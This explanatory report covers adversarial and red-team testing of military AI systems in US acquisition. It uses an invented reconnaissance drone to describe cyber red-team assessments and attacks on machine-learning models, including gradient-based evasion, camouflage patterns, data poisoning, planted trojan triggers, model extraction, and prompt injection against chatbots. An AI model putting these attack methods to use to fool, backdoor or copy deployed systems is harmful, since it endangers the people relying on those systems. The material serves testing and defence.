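# Adversarial and red-team testing in the acquisition of military AI

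## What is adversarial testing, and where does it fit in buying a weapon?

Adversarial testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to learn what an enemy could do to it. Armed forces test aircraft, radios and command software this way, and increasingly systems that contain machine-learning models. These models are programs whose behavior comes from patterns in training data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Adversarial testing is part of test and evaluation, the wider work of finding out whether a weapon does what its buyers need before it reaches the troops in large numbers. Most of the public record comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

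### Three ways of playing the enemy

Testers can break into a system's networks and software, fight it in the field, or attack the machine-learning model inside it. An invented system shows how these approaches differ. A small reconnaissance drone flies along a road with a video camera. An onboard model draws a box around each vehicle it detects and gives the vehicle one of four labels: tank, truck, missile launcher or civilian car. The drone sends the labeled video by radio to a ground station, where a soldier watches it and reports sightings to a headquarters. The company that built the model trained it on a large collection of labeled images and supplies a retrained version every few months.

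A red team is a group authorized to attack a system as an enemy would, to show what an enemy could achieve. A cyber red team would look for a way into the computers around the drone rather than attack its camera. Perhaps the laptop that loads software onto the drone also connects to the base's office network. The team could steal a password on that network and move from there to the ground station. It could then delete launchers from the soldier's screen, freeze the picture or copy the video, even if the model labeled every vehicle correctly.

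An opposing force consists of the people and equipment that play the enemy in a field test. It would jam the drone's satellite navigation signal and radio link, hang netting over its own launchers, and park inflatable tanks in a field as decoys. Some of these attacks affect the hardware and some affect the operator's judgment. An operator who has lost the video feed four times in an hour may stop relying on the drone, and one who trusts it too much may send a patrol to inspect a decoy.

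The remaining kind of test comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on models and defenses against them. Testers with a copy of the drone's model could use a computer to search for a paint pattern that makes the model label a launcher as a truck. Specialists call this evasion. Other attacks corrupt the training images, reconstruct the model by querying it, or plant hidden behavior in it.

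In practice, these kinds of test overlap. The opposing force can paint the computer-designed pattern on a real launcher and see whether it still works when there is dust and the camera is moving. A red team that breaks into the company's network could attack the model by adding mislabeled pictures to its training data. But the weaknesses these tests find need different repairs. Fixing the laptop's security flaw doesn't protect the model against the painted pattern, and a model that resists the pattern doesn't help when the radio link is down. A good result in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the others.

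US policy now covers all of these threats. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's main policy on operational testing, requires testers to use the latest intelligence and to include, where they apply, physical weapons, cyberattack, interference with radio and radar, and threats that use AI. A companion document for systems that contain AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires testers to attack the model as part of live-fire testing, which examines whether a combat-ready system can survive attack and destroy its targets. Fooling the drone's model therefore counts as a threat to the drone's survival in battle, as shooting it down does.

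Testers rely on intelligence because an attack should be threat-representative, meaning that it matches what a real adversary can do. Testers who give themselves powers that no enemy has will find flaws that program managers can reasonably ignore. If they hold back too much, they will learn little about how the system would perform in war.

### Why a good average score is not enough

Ordinary performance testing measures how often a system is right. For an AI system, the Department of Defense defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications over a specific dataset. Suppose the drone's testers pick 10,000 images at random from flights over roads like those where the army expects to use it, and the model labels 9,500 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 95 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That estimate applies only to vehicles that look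 like those in the sampled images.

An enemy has no reason to present vehicles that way. Suppose one paint scheme in a million makes the model classify a launcher as a truck. If each of the 10,000 test images showed a randomly chosen scheme, the chance that even one of them contained a harmful scheme would be about 1 percent. But an enemy with a copy of the model can use a computer to search for one. The computer changes the pattern slightly, checks whether the model's confidence in "launcher" has dropped, keeps the change if it has, and repeats. Once the search succeeds, the enemy can paint the result on every launcher it owns. Accuracy on launchers could then fall close to zero, even though the model would still score 95 percent on the original images.

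To state the difference exactly, let f(x) be the label the model gives to image x, and let y be the correct label. Let S(x) be the set of all versions of the scene an enemy could bring about, including the unaltered one.

- Ordinary accuracy estimates the probability that f(x) = y, for an x drawn at random from the test conditions.
- Robust accuracy is the probability that f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), with x drawn in the same way.

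Under the second definition, an image counts as a failure if even one alteration succeeds, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy and can be far lower. A larger random sample does not close the gap between them. If the model labeled all 10,000 images correctly, testers could say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below about 0.03 percent, but again only for images drawn in the same way.

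Good ordinary testing covers more than easy cases. For AI systems, the Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data, stays hidden from the developers and includes conditions new to the model. This catches a model that has memorized its training images or that fails in snow. Testers also plan combinations of conditions in advance, such as night with rain and heavy traffic, and feed software random or malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. These methods widen the range of cases, but they don't include an opponent who studies the particular model and uses the result of each attempt to choose the next.

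A successful adversarial test proves that a weakness exists, but not how often an enemy would manage to use it. An unsuccessful one shows only that these testers found nothing with the time and access they had, and a better team might still find something. Testers can rarely try everything in S(x), so the robust accuracy they measure is usually higher than the model's true robust accuracy over that set. They must also decide what belongs in S(x). An enemy would need control of the drone's electronics to change single pixels in its video, but could paint a launcher without it, and a model may resist one of these attacks and fail under the other. A buyer needs ordinary testing as well as adversarial testing, because a drone that confuses trucks with tanks on a clear day is a poor purchase even if no one ever attacks it.

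### Who plans and judges the tests

The program manager runs the purchase and answers for its budget and schedule. Under the Department of Defense's operational testing policy, the manager sets up a test team at the start of the program, with testers, users, intelligence staff and specialists in fields such as cyber and AI. The manager also finds the money for the tests, makes sure that stand-ins for enemy equipment are developed early, and keeps a list of the faults that testers find. By law, the money for the required operational tests comes from the funds for the system being tested. This creates a tension for the manager, who has the most to lose from a delay but must pay for the work most likely to cause it.

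The main agreement between the manager and the test team is the test master plan, which sets out what testers will examine, when, by what methods and with what resources. Programs on faster routes often write a shorter "test strategy" that does the same job. The plan is the key document for adversarial tests because jammers, decoys and red teams are scarce and need money and range time, and an attack left out of the plan may get neither.

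A program manager cannot provide independent testing, so each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs operational tests and writes its own evaluation. These agencies include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which also does developmental testing, and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force.

The operational test office, formally the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sits above them. Congress created it in 1983. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cites the M16 rifle as an example of what went wrong before then, when troops received the rifle without adequate testing and it failed in combat. The services generally run the tests, while the office approves plans, analyzes the data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the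 office had 173 systems under oversight at the end of September 2025. During that fiscal year it approved 28 master plans or strategies and 87 individual test plans. It rejected one master plan for lack of resources to check the simulations on which the evaluation would depend. The office now has far fewer people to do this work, after staff cuts examined in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

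### From requirement to update

A purchase begins with a requirement, a statement of what the force needs the system to do. A new procedure for writing requirements, the Joint Forces Requirement Process, replaced the older system in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Adversarial testing comes later, but the wording of the requirement limits what it can prove. If the requirement for the drone reads "label 90 percent of vehicles correctly," the company can dismiss a test with a painted launcher as unfair. A requirement that names netting, decoys and paint gives testers a standard to apply. Policy therefore calls for test planning to start alongside the buying strategy, with an assessment of which functions the mission depends on and which threats could disable them.

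The contract comes next, and it determines what testers can examine. The Department of Defense has test organizations work with the program manager so that contracts for AI systems include access to the training data, the model's design and trained parameters, and the company's training methods. If the drone contract left this out, the army might know less about the model than an enemy who captured a drone. Testers could still show the drone pictures and record its answers, but they could not inspect the training images for tampering or use the model's parameters to guide a search for the worst paint pattern.

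During design, contractors and government staff carry out developmental testing to find and fix faults. Testers can try early versions of all three kinds of attack at this stage. Attacks on the model can come first, because they need only the model and a computer. Cyber testers can probe a laboratory copy of the ground station, and a prototype can fly against a jammer at a test range. Faults cost less to correct now than later. If the paint pattern fools the model, the company can retrain it before anyone has built a hundred drones around it.

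The program then builds a small number of production-standard systems. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* calls this low-rate initial production and lists supplying systems for operational testing as one of its purposes. Operational testing is meant to show whether the system works in combat. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes it as a government-run evaluation of a system's effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions, whereas developmental testing informs the design.

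For the drone, ordinary soldiers would fly production models on a realistic mission, with the army's own cyber defenders at work. The opposing force plays its largest role at this stage. Cyber testers first look for weaknesses with the program's help (the cooperative assessment), and a red team then attacks the unit during its mission (the adversarial assessment). Testers can put patterns that fooled the model in the laboratory onto real vehicles. They can also combine attacks, for instance by jamming the link as a painted launcher drives past, to see whether the crew notices that something is wrong.

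For major programs, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Director to approve the test plans in writing before operational testing starts. It bars employees of the system's maker from taking part, except in work that the department plans for them to do when the system goes to war. An assessment based only on simulation or program documents does not count as the required test.

The next step is the decision on full production. A major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete and Congress's defense committees have received the Director's report. The Director gives an opinion in the report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The weapon doesn't have to pass, so officials can read that the drone mistakes painted launchers for trucks and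 still order a thousand. A cheap drone might also fall below the cost threshold for a major program, though the operational test office can designate smaller programs for oversight if they provide a critical capability or attract high interest in Congress or the department.

Fielding, the handover to military units for real use, usually follows the final production decision, but it can come earlier. If the department sends a system into operational use before that decision, the same law requires the Director to report as soon as practicable.

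Follow-on testing examines changes to the system, its missions or the threats against it, and policy calls for more frequent follow-on tests of systems that contain AI. Retraining is an obvious reason to test the drone again. The Department of Defense notes in its manual that the same training images can produce different models on different runs, so testers cannot assume that a new version resists the patterns the previous one resisted. A software patch or a new radio also gives a cyber red team or a jammer something new to attack.

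The full sequence is slow. GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. The middle tier, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, replaces the usual initial operational test with an operational demonstration. The urgent route, for needs that can be met in under two years, leaves part of the evaluation until after deployment. The software route requires a first delivery within a year of committing funds and new capabilities at least annually after that, so operational testers work alongside the developers and examine successive releases.

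## How does a cyber red team test a weapon before fielding?

Before a red team attacks a unit in the field, other testers should have studied the weapon's requirements, mapped the ways into it and broken into laboratory copies. Two manuals set the US rules for this work. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, took effect on February 25, 2026, and covers testing during design. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing*, took effect on December 9, 2024, and replaced a 2018 memorandum on cyber testing in acquisition programs. It covers operational and live-fire testing, including tests involving cyberattack, explosives, jamming, and chemical and nuclear weapons.

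The rules issued in December 2024 and February 2026 may change soon. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

### Finding the ways in

The program manager starts by setting up a cyber working group before the first request for proposals goes out to companies. The group includes cyber testers and, if the weapon requires them, experts in subjects such as embedded computers or AI. It asks an intelligence organization to analyze the threats to the weapon.

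The group first reads the requirements to check that testers can measure them, and recommends changes to any that are too vague. "The crew shall have a trustworthy picture again within 15 minutes of detecting an intrusion" gives testers a time limit to measure against, while "The ground station shall be secure" is too vague to test. The group then matches each cyber requirement to a test event and to the decision the result will inform.

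The same group helps write the contract. Under the Department of War manual, the group works with the contracting officer to secure government access to the company's laboratories and design data. The contract should also make the company responsible for repairs if the government rejects the system over flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The group next maps the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could get into the system or affect it. For the invented drone, the map would show the radio link, the ground station, the laptop that loads software, the company's update server and the soldiers who know the passwords. The manual also directs the group to points that are easier to overlook, including the tools that companies use to write and distribute software, internal data lines that don't use internet protocols, and outside services such as electric power. The group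 draws the map as a diagram that connects the entry points to the functions the mission depends on.

### Choosing what to attack

Such a map usually contains more entry points than a team has time to attack. Testers set priorities with a mission-based risk assessment, which ranks possible attacks by the harm they would do to a military mission. The assessment draws on the map, the system's design, intelligence about the adversary, known vulnerabilities, earlier test results and the incident response plan. It also requires at least one concrete mission, since the same flaw can be harmless in one mission and disastrous in another.

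The method centers on a wargame, often held around a table. The attacking team proposes a route through the system, one step at a time. Design engineers can judge whether each step would work, the defending team can try to stop it, and operators can explain how it would affect the mission if it succeeded. Maintainers and intelligence staff join if they are available.

Suppose an early scan of the drone's ground station finds two flaws. One, in the software that stores training records, has nearly the highest possible severity score. The other, a password shared by every technician's laptop, has a middling score. At the table, an operator points out that the artillery fires on the drone's reports without waiting for a second source. An attacker could reach the screen where those reports originate through a laptop but not through the training-records software, so the group ranks the shared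 password first.

The assessment produces detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of likely vulnerabilities, and recommendations for repairs and tests. Testers then try the predicted attacks on real equipment or a realistic copy, because the wargame records only what the participants believe would happen. The ranked list also omits any attack the participants did not imagine. The Department of War manual therefore calls for the assessment to "inform, and not limit, future testing," and instructs testers to look for vulnerabilities that the wargame did not predict.

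The group has to repeat the exercise as the system, the threat or the mission changes, and manual 5000.99 requires an update at every acquisition decision. That pace can be hard to keep for a complicated weapon. The F-35 fighter program began the first phase of its assessment in the summer of 2022, and DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 described it as nearly complete.

### Breaking in during development

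In developmental cyber testing, testers find a flaw, engineers fix it, and testers try again, over repeated rounds. The company runs some tests and the government runs others, but government staff must at least observe every company test. All testers must be independent of the people developing the system.

Early rounds of testing often take place on a cyber range, an isolated network built for attacks, or in a laboratory that connects real components to simulated surroundings. Testers can crash a computer there without endangering a crew. On a closed range, they don't need a certified red team or the authorization a system must have before it connects to defense networks.

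The Department of War manual describes 26 types of test. In cooperative tests, testers work openly with the engineers. They read design documents, scan for known flaws, take compiled software apart and check whether an attacker could tamper with a supplier's parts. In adversarial tests, they copy the techniques of real attackers and try to disrupt a mission function while the system's defenses are running. Even then they are supposed to collaborate with the program, because test time is short. A team that has spent two days failing to get past a firewall might ask the engineers to let it through. Specialists call a mix of the two approaches purple teaming. Purple teaming needs careful scheduling, because an engineer who changes a setting during an attack can spoil the result.

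Under the manual's new rules, a test plan also may not exclude a component because it has unrepaired weaknesses or because people know it will fail, and the test team may not change the plan later for those reasons. A program office that expects its ground station to fail has a reason to leave it out of the test. If the office could do so, a clean report might only reflect which parts the office chose to expose.

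When the company delivers the system, the test team recommends that the program manager either accept it or send it back for repair. The team enters the system's flaws in a department database. The team must finish checking the repairs and the cyber requirements before the last review that clears the system for operational testing.

Testers can begin attacking a system well before that review. The Air Force's T-7A training jet program completed its sixth adversarial developmental test in a Boeing laboratory in August 2025, before operational testing, according to DOT&E. The office still recommended cyber risk assessments of the aircraft itself and its data link, because a laboratory reproduces only part of what an attacker could reach.

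### The cooperative assessment

For operational testing, the system should have the hardware, software and network connections it will have in service. The cooperative assessment usually comes first. Testers need an approved plan, system passwords, a list of the software components and the results of earlier tests. The operational test agency's cyber specialists do the work, with help from the program's engineers and system administrators.

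The testers scan the system with and without an administrator's password, because a scan with the password reveals flaws inside a machine that an outsider's scan would miss. The scans must cover at least the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of known software weaknesses. The testers then find out which flaws they can exploit and how much access each one gives them. Their report lists every vulnerability with its location, severity score and patch status, and describes the access they gained.

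The program's help lets testers cover much of the system in a limited time, and the red team can use what they find. But cooperative testing can't show whether an ordinary unit would notice an intruder or could carry on with its mission. The Department of Defense manual requires new cooperative testing for each acquisition decision. Whether a program must also repeat the adversarial tests depends on its acquisition route.

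### An adversarial assessment from start to finish

DOT&E often puts its cyber findings on weapons only in classified reports, so outsiders rarely learn how an attack unfolded. A hypothetical assessment of the drone, based on the rules in manual 5000.99, shows how such a test could run.

The planners begin by asking an intelligence organization how an enemy would attack the drone. The test must represent both the most likely and the most dangerous attacks that intelligence has validated. In this case, the most likely attack is stealing a password from the base's office network. The most dangerous is sending a false software update through the supplier.

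The operational test agency then writes the plan, which lists the attack techniques, tools, measures of mission performance and rules of engagement. For developmental tests, manual 5000.103 requires those rules to include separate lists of approved and prohibited targets, and the drone's planners adopt the same practice. The red team may tamper with the video, but it may not touch the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. It may explore freely within such limits. Because the team will work on defense networks, the National Security Agency must have certified it. If the drone is under the operational test office's oversight, the final plan must reach the office at least 30 days before the test.

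The planners also decide where the red team starts. The Department of Defense manual sets out three conditions and requires testers to try each one that applies to the system:

- The attacker has no access of any kind, like a hacker on the public internet.
- The attacker can reach the system over a network but can't touch it, like an intruder with a stolen password.
- The attacker has both network and physical access, like a corrupt technician with the laptop in hand.

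If the team started only from outside the firewall, it might spend two weeks trying to get through, and the army would learn nothing about what happens once an enemy is inside. Controllers can also give the team a "white card," a simulated event such as a soldier clicking on a malicious link. The final report must list every white card and its effect on the result, because an attack that depended on one is weaker evidence than an attack that succeeded unaided.

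On the day of the attack, soldiers are flying the drone in search of missile launchers, and the unit's own cyber defenders are on duty. At 9:00 the red team logs in to the office network with a stolen password. It reaches the ground station through the laptop at 9:40, and at 10:00 it starts deleting launchers from the soldiers' screen. The team logs every command, including those that fail, with the time, tool, machines and level of access. Analysts will later compare this log with the defenders' records to separate real detections from false alarms.

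At 10:35 a patrol radios in a launcher that the screen doesn't show. The defenders trace the problem to the laptop and disconnect it at 11:20. This also stops technicians from preparing a second drone. Testers must record that damage, because a defensive action can hurt a mission too. By 12:30 the defenders have restored the ground station from a backup, and the crew is working normally.

Testers then sort the results under four measures. The manuals group them under slightly different names, such as "prevent" and "mitigate."

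| Measure | Question | What testers record | Result for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Did the defenses stop the attack? | The actions that the defenses blocked, how they did it, and the actions that got through | Attacks from the internet failed, but the stolen password worked |
| Detect | Did anyone notice? | Who or what noticed, how long it took, and any false alarms | A patrol noticed 95 minutes after the first login |
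| React | Did the unit contain the attacker? | The response, how long it took, whether it worked, and any harm it did | The defenders cut off the laptop 45 minutes after detection |
| Recover | Did the system and the mission come back? | How long it took, and whether the recovery was full or partial | Full recovery came 70 minutes after the defenders cut off the laptop |

These times depend on the starting point. Detection took 35 minutes instead of 95 when measured from the first deletion on the screen. Defenders who expect an attack will watch more closely than usual, so the test plan has to explain how testers will find out what the defenders knew in advance. One attack also produces only one set of times, and a different shift might do much better or worse.

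A commander will care most about how an attack affects the mission. Suppose the crew reported 18 of 20 launchers on a day without an attack and 7 of 20 during the red team's attack. The commander would learn far more from that drop than from the fact that the red team controlled a server. If the crew had still reported 18, perhaps because it checked the screen against the raw video, the same break-in would matter much less.

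### The KC-46A tanker

The KC-46A, a refueling tanker that Boeing builds from its 767 airliner, shows how long the sequence can take. Its public record covers several years of cyber tests, although the tanker is not an AI-enabled weapon.

Operational testing began in May 2019. In October 2020 the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) carried out a cooperative test but could not follow the test plan, according to DOT&E. AFOTEC had similar problems in July 2021 when it conducted part of an adversarial assessment. These dates are not entirely consistent with an earlier DOT&E report, which put an adversarial assessment in December 2020.

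DOT&E reported at the time that the third and final phase of cooperative testing started in September 2023. AFOTEC's *KC-46A IOT&E reaches new milestone* describes how 18 cyber testers from four organizations openly examined the tanker's radios, flight-deck electronics and onboard Ethernet network at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. They worked through seven objectives and 32 test cards, the sheets that set out the steps of a test. During the September visit they built a realistic refueling mission around the tests, and they used it when they returned in December. The preparations took a year, and AFOTEC's lead planner said that an event like this normally takes four to five months of testing over several visits. The base also had to provide an aircraft, an aircrew and a maintenance crew, so such a test could easily slip in a busy fleet.

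AFOTEC completed two adversarial assessments of the KC-46A tanker in December 2024, about five years and seven months after operational testing began. DOT&E's *KC-46A Pegasus* notes that Air Mobility Command had already approved the tanker for deployment with limitations, and that evaluators had analyzed maintenance data from more than 90,000 flight hours. The assessments therefore came too late to inform the decision to let crews fly real missions, though their results could still guide repairs.

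The COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed to the delay by suspending operational testing for a time. AFOTEC may also have had more work to do because the test plan was not followed in 2020 and similar trouble arose in 2021. Cyber testing did not have to wait for repairs to the tanker's best-known problems, its remote camera system and refueling boom. Those repairs were still keeping the Air Force from finishing the rest of operational testing when DOT&E reported in March 2026. By then the Air Force had issued a report on the cyber tests, but DOT&E's public account contained none of the findings.

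A program can run both cooperative and adversarial cyber tests within six months. The Air Force tested the MH-139A, a helicopter that carries security forces at nuclear missile bases, from January to June 2025. It conducted two phases of each type of cyber test, all before the decision on full production.

### What the process misses in an AI-enabled weapon

The invented attack changed what the soldier saw after the drone's model had run, so the assessment does not show how the model responds to deceptive input.

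On the day of the attack, an enemy with a painted launcher only has to drive it into the camera's view, without any of the red team's starting access. The four cyber measures would probably miss the attack. The defenses have no intruder to block, the monitoring software receives ordinary video and well-formed labels, and the defenders have nobody to remove from the network. Even if someone discovered the trick, restoring the ground station from a backup would leave the same weakness in the drone's model.

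Both manuals cover attacks on AI. The Department of War manual tells the working group to consider the poisoning of training data and model parameters, attempts to extract the model, and "altered analytics and other attacks." The Department of Defense manual has a similar but shorter entry. Both ask testers only to "consider" these attacks, and none of the 26 test types in the newer manual specifically tests how a model responds to deceptive input. A program could therefore work through that list and produce a thorough cyber report without learning how often its model mistakes a painted launcher for a truck.

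A good risk assessment might close the gap if an AI specialist at the wargame raised the possibility of an attack on the model. But the manual calls for AI experts in the working group only "as appropriate," and the group's other sources are unlikely to help. A catalog of known software flaws, for example, won't contain a paint pattern that fools one particular drone. The separate manual on AI-enabled systems, 5000.101, however, requires attacks on the model itself.

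Even a red team that reaches the model's training data has shown only that an enemy could tamper with the pictures. To learn what the tampering would do, testers would have to train a copy of the model on the altered data and see which vehicles it gets wrong.

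## Which further attacks must be tested when a system contains machine learning?

As well as the usual cyber and field tests, a system that contains machine learning must be tested against evasion (as with the painted launcher), poisoning and extraction. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which the model learns. Extraction means querying the model to copy it or to learn about its training data. An enemy poisons a model during training, but can attempt evasion or extraction only once the model works.

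The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, concludes that the most likely risks to an AI-enabled system come through cyber access to its data, model or software. But it also lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the attacks that can work despite strong cyber defenses.

### Evasion

Evasion is easiest for an attacker who knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Specialists call this a white-box attack. For the invented drone, a computer would start with a picture x of a launcher and calculate how a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error. It would then change all the pixels at once and repeat the step many times:

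x_new = P(x_old + a·g)

Here g is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and a is the size of the step. P replaces the result with the closest image in S(x), the set of scenes the enemy could create. The attacker may want one particular label, such as "truck," or any label except "launcher."

In a black-box attack, the enemy sees only the model's answers. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An enemy with a captured drone could show its camera 1,000 pictures in about three hours, at ten seconds each.

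An enemy that doesn't have one of the army's drones could train a substitute model on photographs of its own vehicles and design a paint pattern to fool it. Such patterns often fool the drone's model too, because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Keeping the drone's model secret therefore gives only partial protection. Testers can measure this protection by designing one pattern with the real model's parameters and another with a substitute, then trying both on the real model. If the first works far more often, the army has a strong reason to keep its drones out of enemy hands.

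Evasion works on physical objects as well as digital images. Researchers have misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. A detector like the drone's is a harder target, because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales, and the pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

Attackers sometimes use simple tricks instead of computed ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that had left the detector's image model uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, which used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Testers of the drone should therefore try mud, tarpaulins and plywood panels as well as the computer-designed paint.

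Testers also need to attack the system as delivered. Companies often store a model's numbers at lower precision to fit it onto a small onboard computer, and this can make the model easier to fool. Testers who attack only the full-size model in the company's laboratory may miss weaknesses in the delivered version. If the company has added a defense, testers also need to design an attack with that defense in mind. Many published defenses have failed against such attacks, including 13 defeated by one group of researchers. Adding an infrared camera may not help, because an attack on one type of sensor can still mislead a model that combines several.

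### Poisoning

To poison the drone's model, an enemy needs some influence over the training images, their labels, the training software or the model's parameters. In a crude attack, the enemy mislabels images until the model gets worse at everything. This may require mislabeling a large share of the training set, and ordinary accuracy tests will usually reveal the damage.

A targeted attack is harder to notice. The enemy might corrupt only the training images of one new type of launcher, so that the model mislabels that type and handles everything else normally. The enemy could also plant a trojan, such as a rule that any vehicle with a white diamond on its roof is a civilian car. To do this, the enemy would need to influence the training images and later paint the diamond on its launchers.

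An enemy could reach the training set by breaking into the company or by planting pictures in a public image collection that the company uses. If the company retrains the model on video from real missions, the enemy can also stage scenes for the drone to film. The enemy could not choose the labels for those scenes. However, researchers have built poisoning attacks that work with correct labels, though they typically need more images.

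Most real poisoning cases have involved models that kept learning after release. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. For the drone, testers should ask where the pictures for each retraining come from and who could have influenced them.

Testers can't rule out a trojan just by trying the delivered model on many pictures. The National Academies committee considered it impractical to test every possible trigger. But testers can plant a known attack and see what happens. Suppose the drone's training set has 50,000 images. The testers copy it, alter 50 of the images and train a new model. They can then check three things:

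- whether the company's data checks find the altered images
- whether the new model makes the mistake the attacker wanted
- whether the software that monitors the model in use notices the mistake

The committee recommended testing the monitor with a simulated attack. The testers should train several clean and several poisoned models, because two training runs can differ by chance. They need the training data, the company's methods and enough computing time, so the program has to arrange these early.

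The Department of Defense's definition of poisoning also covers the data used to validate and test a model. This is sensible because an enemy could help a bad model pass by replacing difficult pictures in the test set with easy ones.

### Extraction

Extracting a copy of a model requires only the ability to give it inputs and see its answers. An enemy with a captured drone could show it thousands of pictures, record the labels and train a copy to give the same ones. A copy that responds to launchers in roughly the same way could be good enough for designing paint that fools the drone. The enemy would not need a copy that behaves identically on every input, which is very hard to obtain in general, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

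Extraction is therefore often a step toward evasion, and testers can measure it by how much it helps an attacker evade the model. They would record how many queries they used to build the copy, design a pattern against the copy, and count how often that pattern fools the real model. They should also check whether someone with physical access to the drone could read the model's file from memory, which would make the queries unnecessary. Researchers have also recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware running them.

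Queries can also reveal facts about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the enemy tries to find out whether a particular picture was in the training set. A positive answer might reveal that the army had photographed a launcher that the enemy thought was hidden. Property inference concerns the set as a whole. If it showed that the set had almost no pictures of snow, the enemy might choose to move its launchers in winter.

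A company can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but well-resourced attackers can get around these measures. The measures are especially weak on a captured drone because the owner can no longer see what the enemy is doing.

### What the Pentagon's manual requires

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which took effect on December 9, 2024, requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." Testers must also consider the new ways to attack the system through its data, model and sensors.

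The list is short, and the manual doesn't specify how much the attacker should know, how many attacks to try or how well the model must resist them. Its glossary has no entry for "counter-AI techniques," and it defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI, which is an ordinary use of the technology rather than an attack. "Interrogation" means querying an AI system for information, so it overlaps with what NIST calls extraction. Two programs could meet the same requirement with quite different tests. A planner can reduce the confusion by defining each attack in the test plan.

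The duty is also weaker outside live-fire testing. Tests of the model by itself "may include" its performance under attack, and the manual's list of required contents for the test master plan doesn't mention attacks on the model by name. A program office could therefore put off testing such attacks until the live-fire tests, when repairs are likely to cost more.

The manual is more specific about access and data. The program manager must secure the testers' access to the model and its training data and, together with the test organizations, appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets. The independent dataset that testers withhold from the developers should grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which the system will operate. However, the withheld pictures test resistance to attack only if they include attacks.

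Detailed test plans must account for malicious poisoning and record when and how often the company trains the model, including any training during a test. The program also needs a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria for when to test it again.

These rules apply mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's model does. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI." If the company added a language model to the ground station to summarize the day's sightings, the manual's required attacks would not apply to it, but the Department of Defense's general policy on operational testing still would. The department planned to update the manual once test procedures for the excluded types had matured.

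The exclusion leaves program offices with the least guidance on the systems for which attacks on them are changing fastest. It made some sense in 2024 because testers had more established methods for image classifiers than for chatbots.

### Two catalogs of attacks

Planners can find much of the missing detail in two public catalogs. The National Academies committee had expected attacks on AI to change rapidly for a time, with more consistent ways of classifying them to follow. Both catalogs now provide some of that classification.

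The current edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) separates attacks on predictive AI, such as the drone's classifier, from attacks on generative AI. It also classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. These capabilities include control over training data, control over the model, and the ability to submit queries. The taxonomy describes defenses and their limits, but leaves conventional hacking to other catalogs. It is most useful for stating exactly what a test assumes about the attacker.

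The second catalog, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2026), follows an attacker's steps from gathering information to causing damage. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 "tactics," which are goals such as getting into a system or stealing passwords, with specific techniques for reaching them. It suits a planner who wants to combine a cyberattack with an attack on the model. ATLAS also counts access to the physical scene where a sensor collects data as access to the model, so it covers driving a painted launcher past the drone. An older copy of the catalog, kept by the threat-sharing project MISP, has an entry on physical countermeasures that includes printed patterns, disguises, decoys and lights that interfere with sensors.

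MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a test plan should state which release it used. Many recent additions concern language models and AI agents, which can take actions with little human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that helped add more than 45 techniques and variants and more than 20 case studies. Its members included banks, software companies and a hospital chain. The project's first ready-made attack scenarios targeted office chatbots with prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds hostile instructions to a language model. A team testing a reconnaissance drone will therefore have to develop more of its own material.

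Neither catalog estimates how likely a particular enemy is to use an attack, or what the attack would do to a military mission. ATLAS gives techniques a "maturity" rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind their use. The lowest rating, "feasible," means that a technique has worked in research. An enemy's laboratory could still be preparing an attack with that rating, and a technique that criminals use every day may be useless against a drone. NIST's guide does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. For the drone, intelligence staff would have to judge what the enemy can do, and the mission-based risk assessment would have to estimate the harm.

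### From a catalog entry to a test plan

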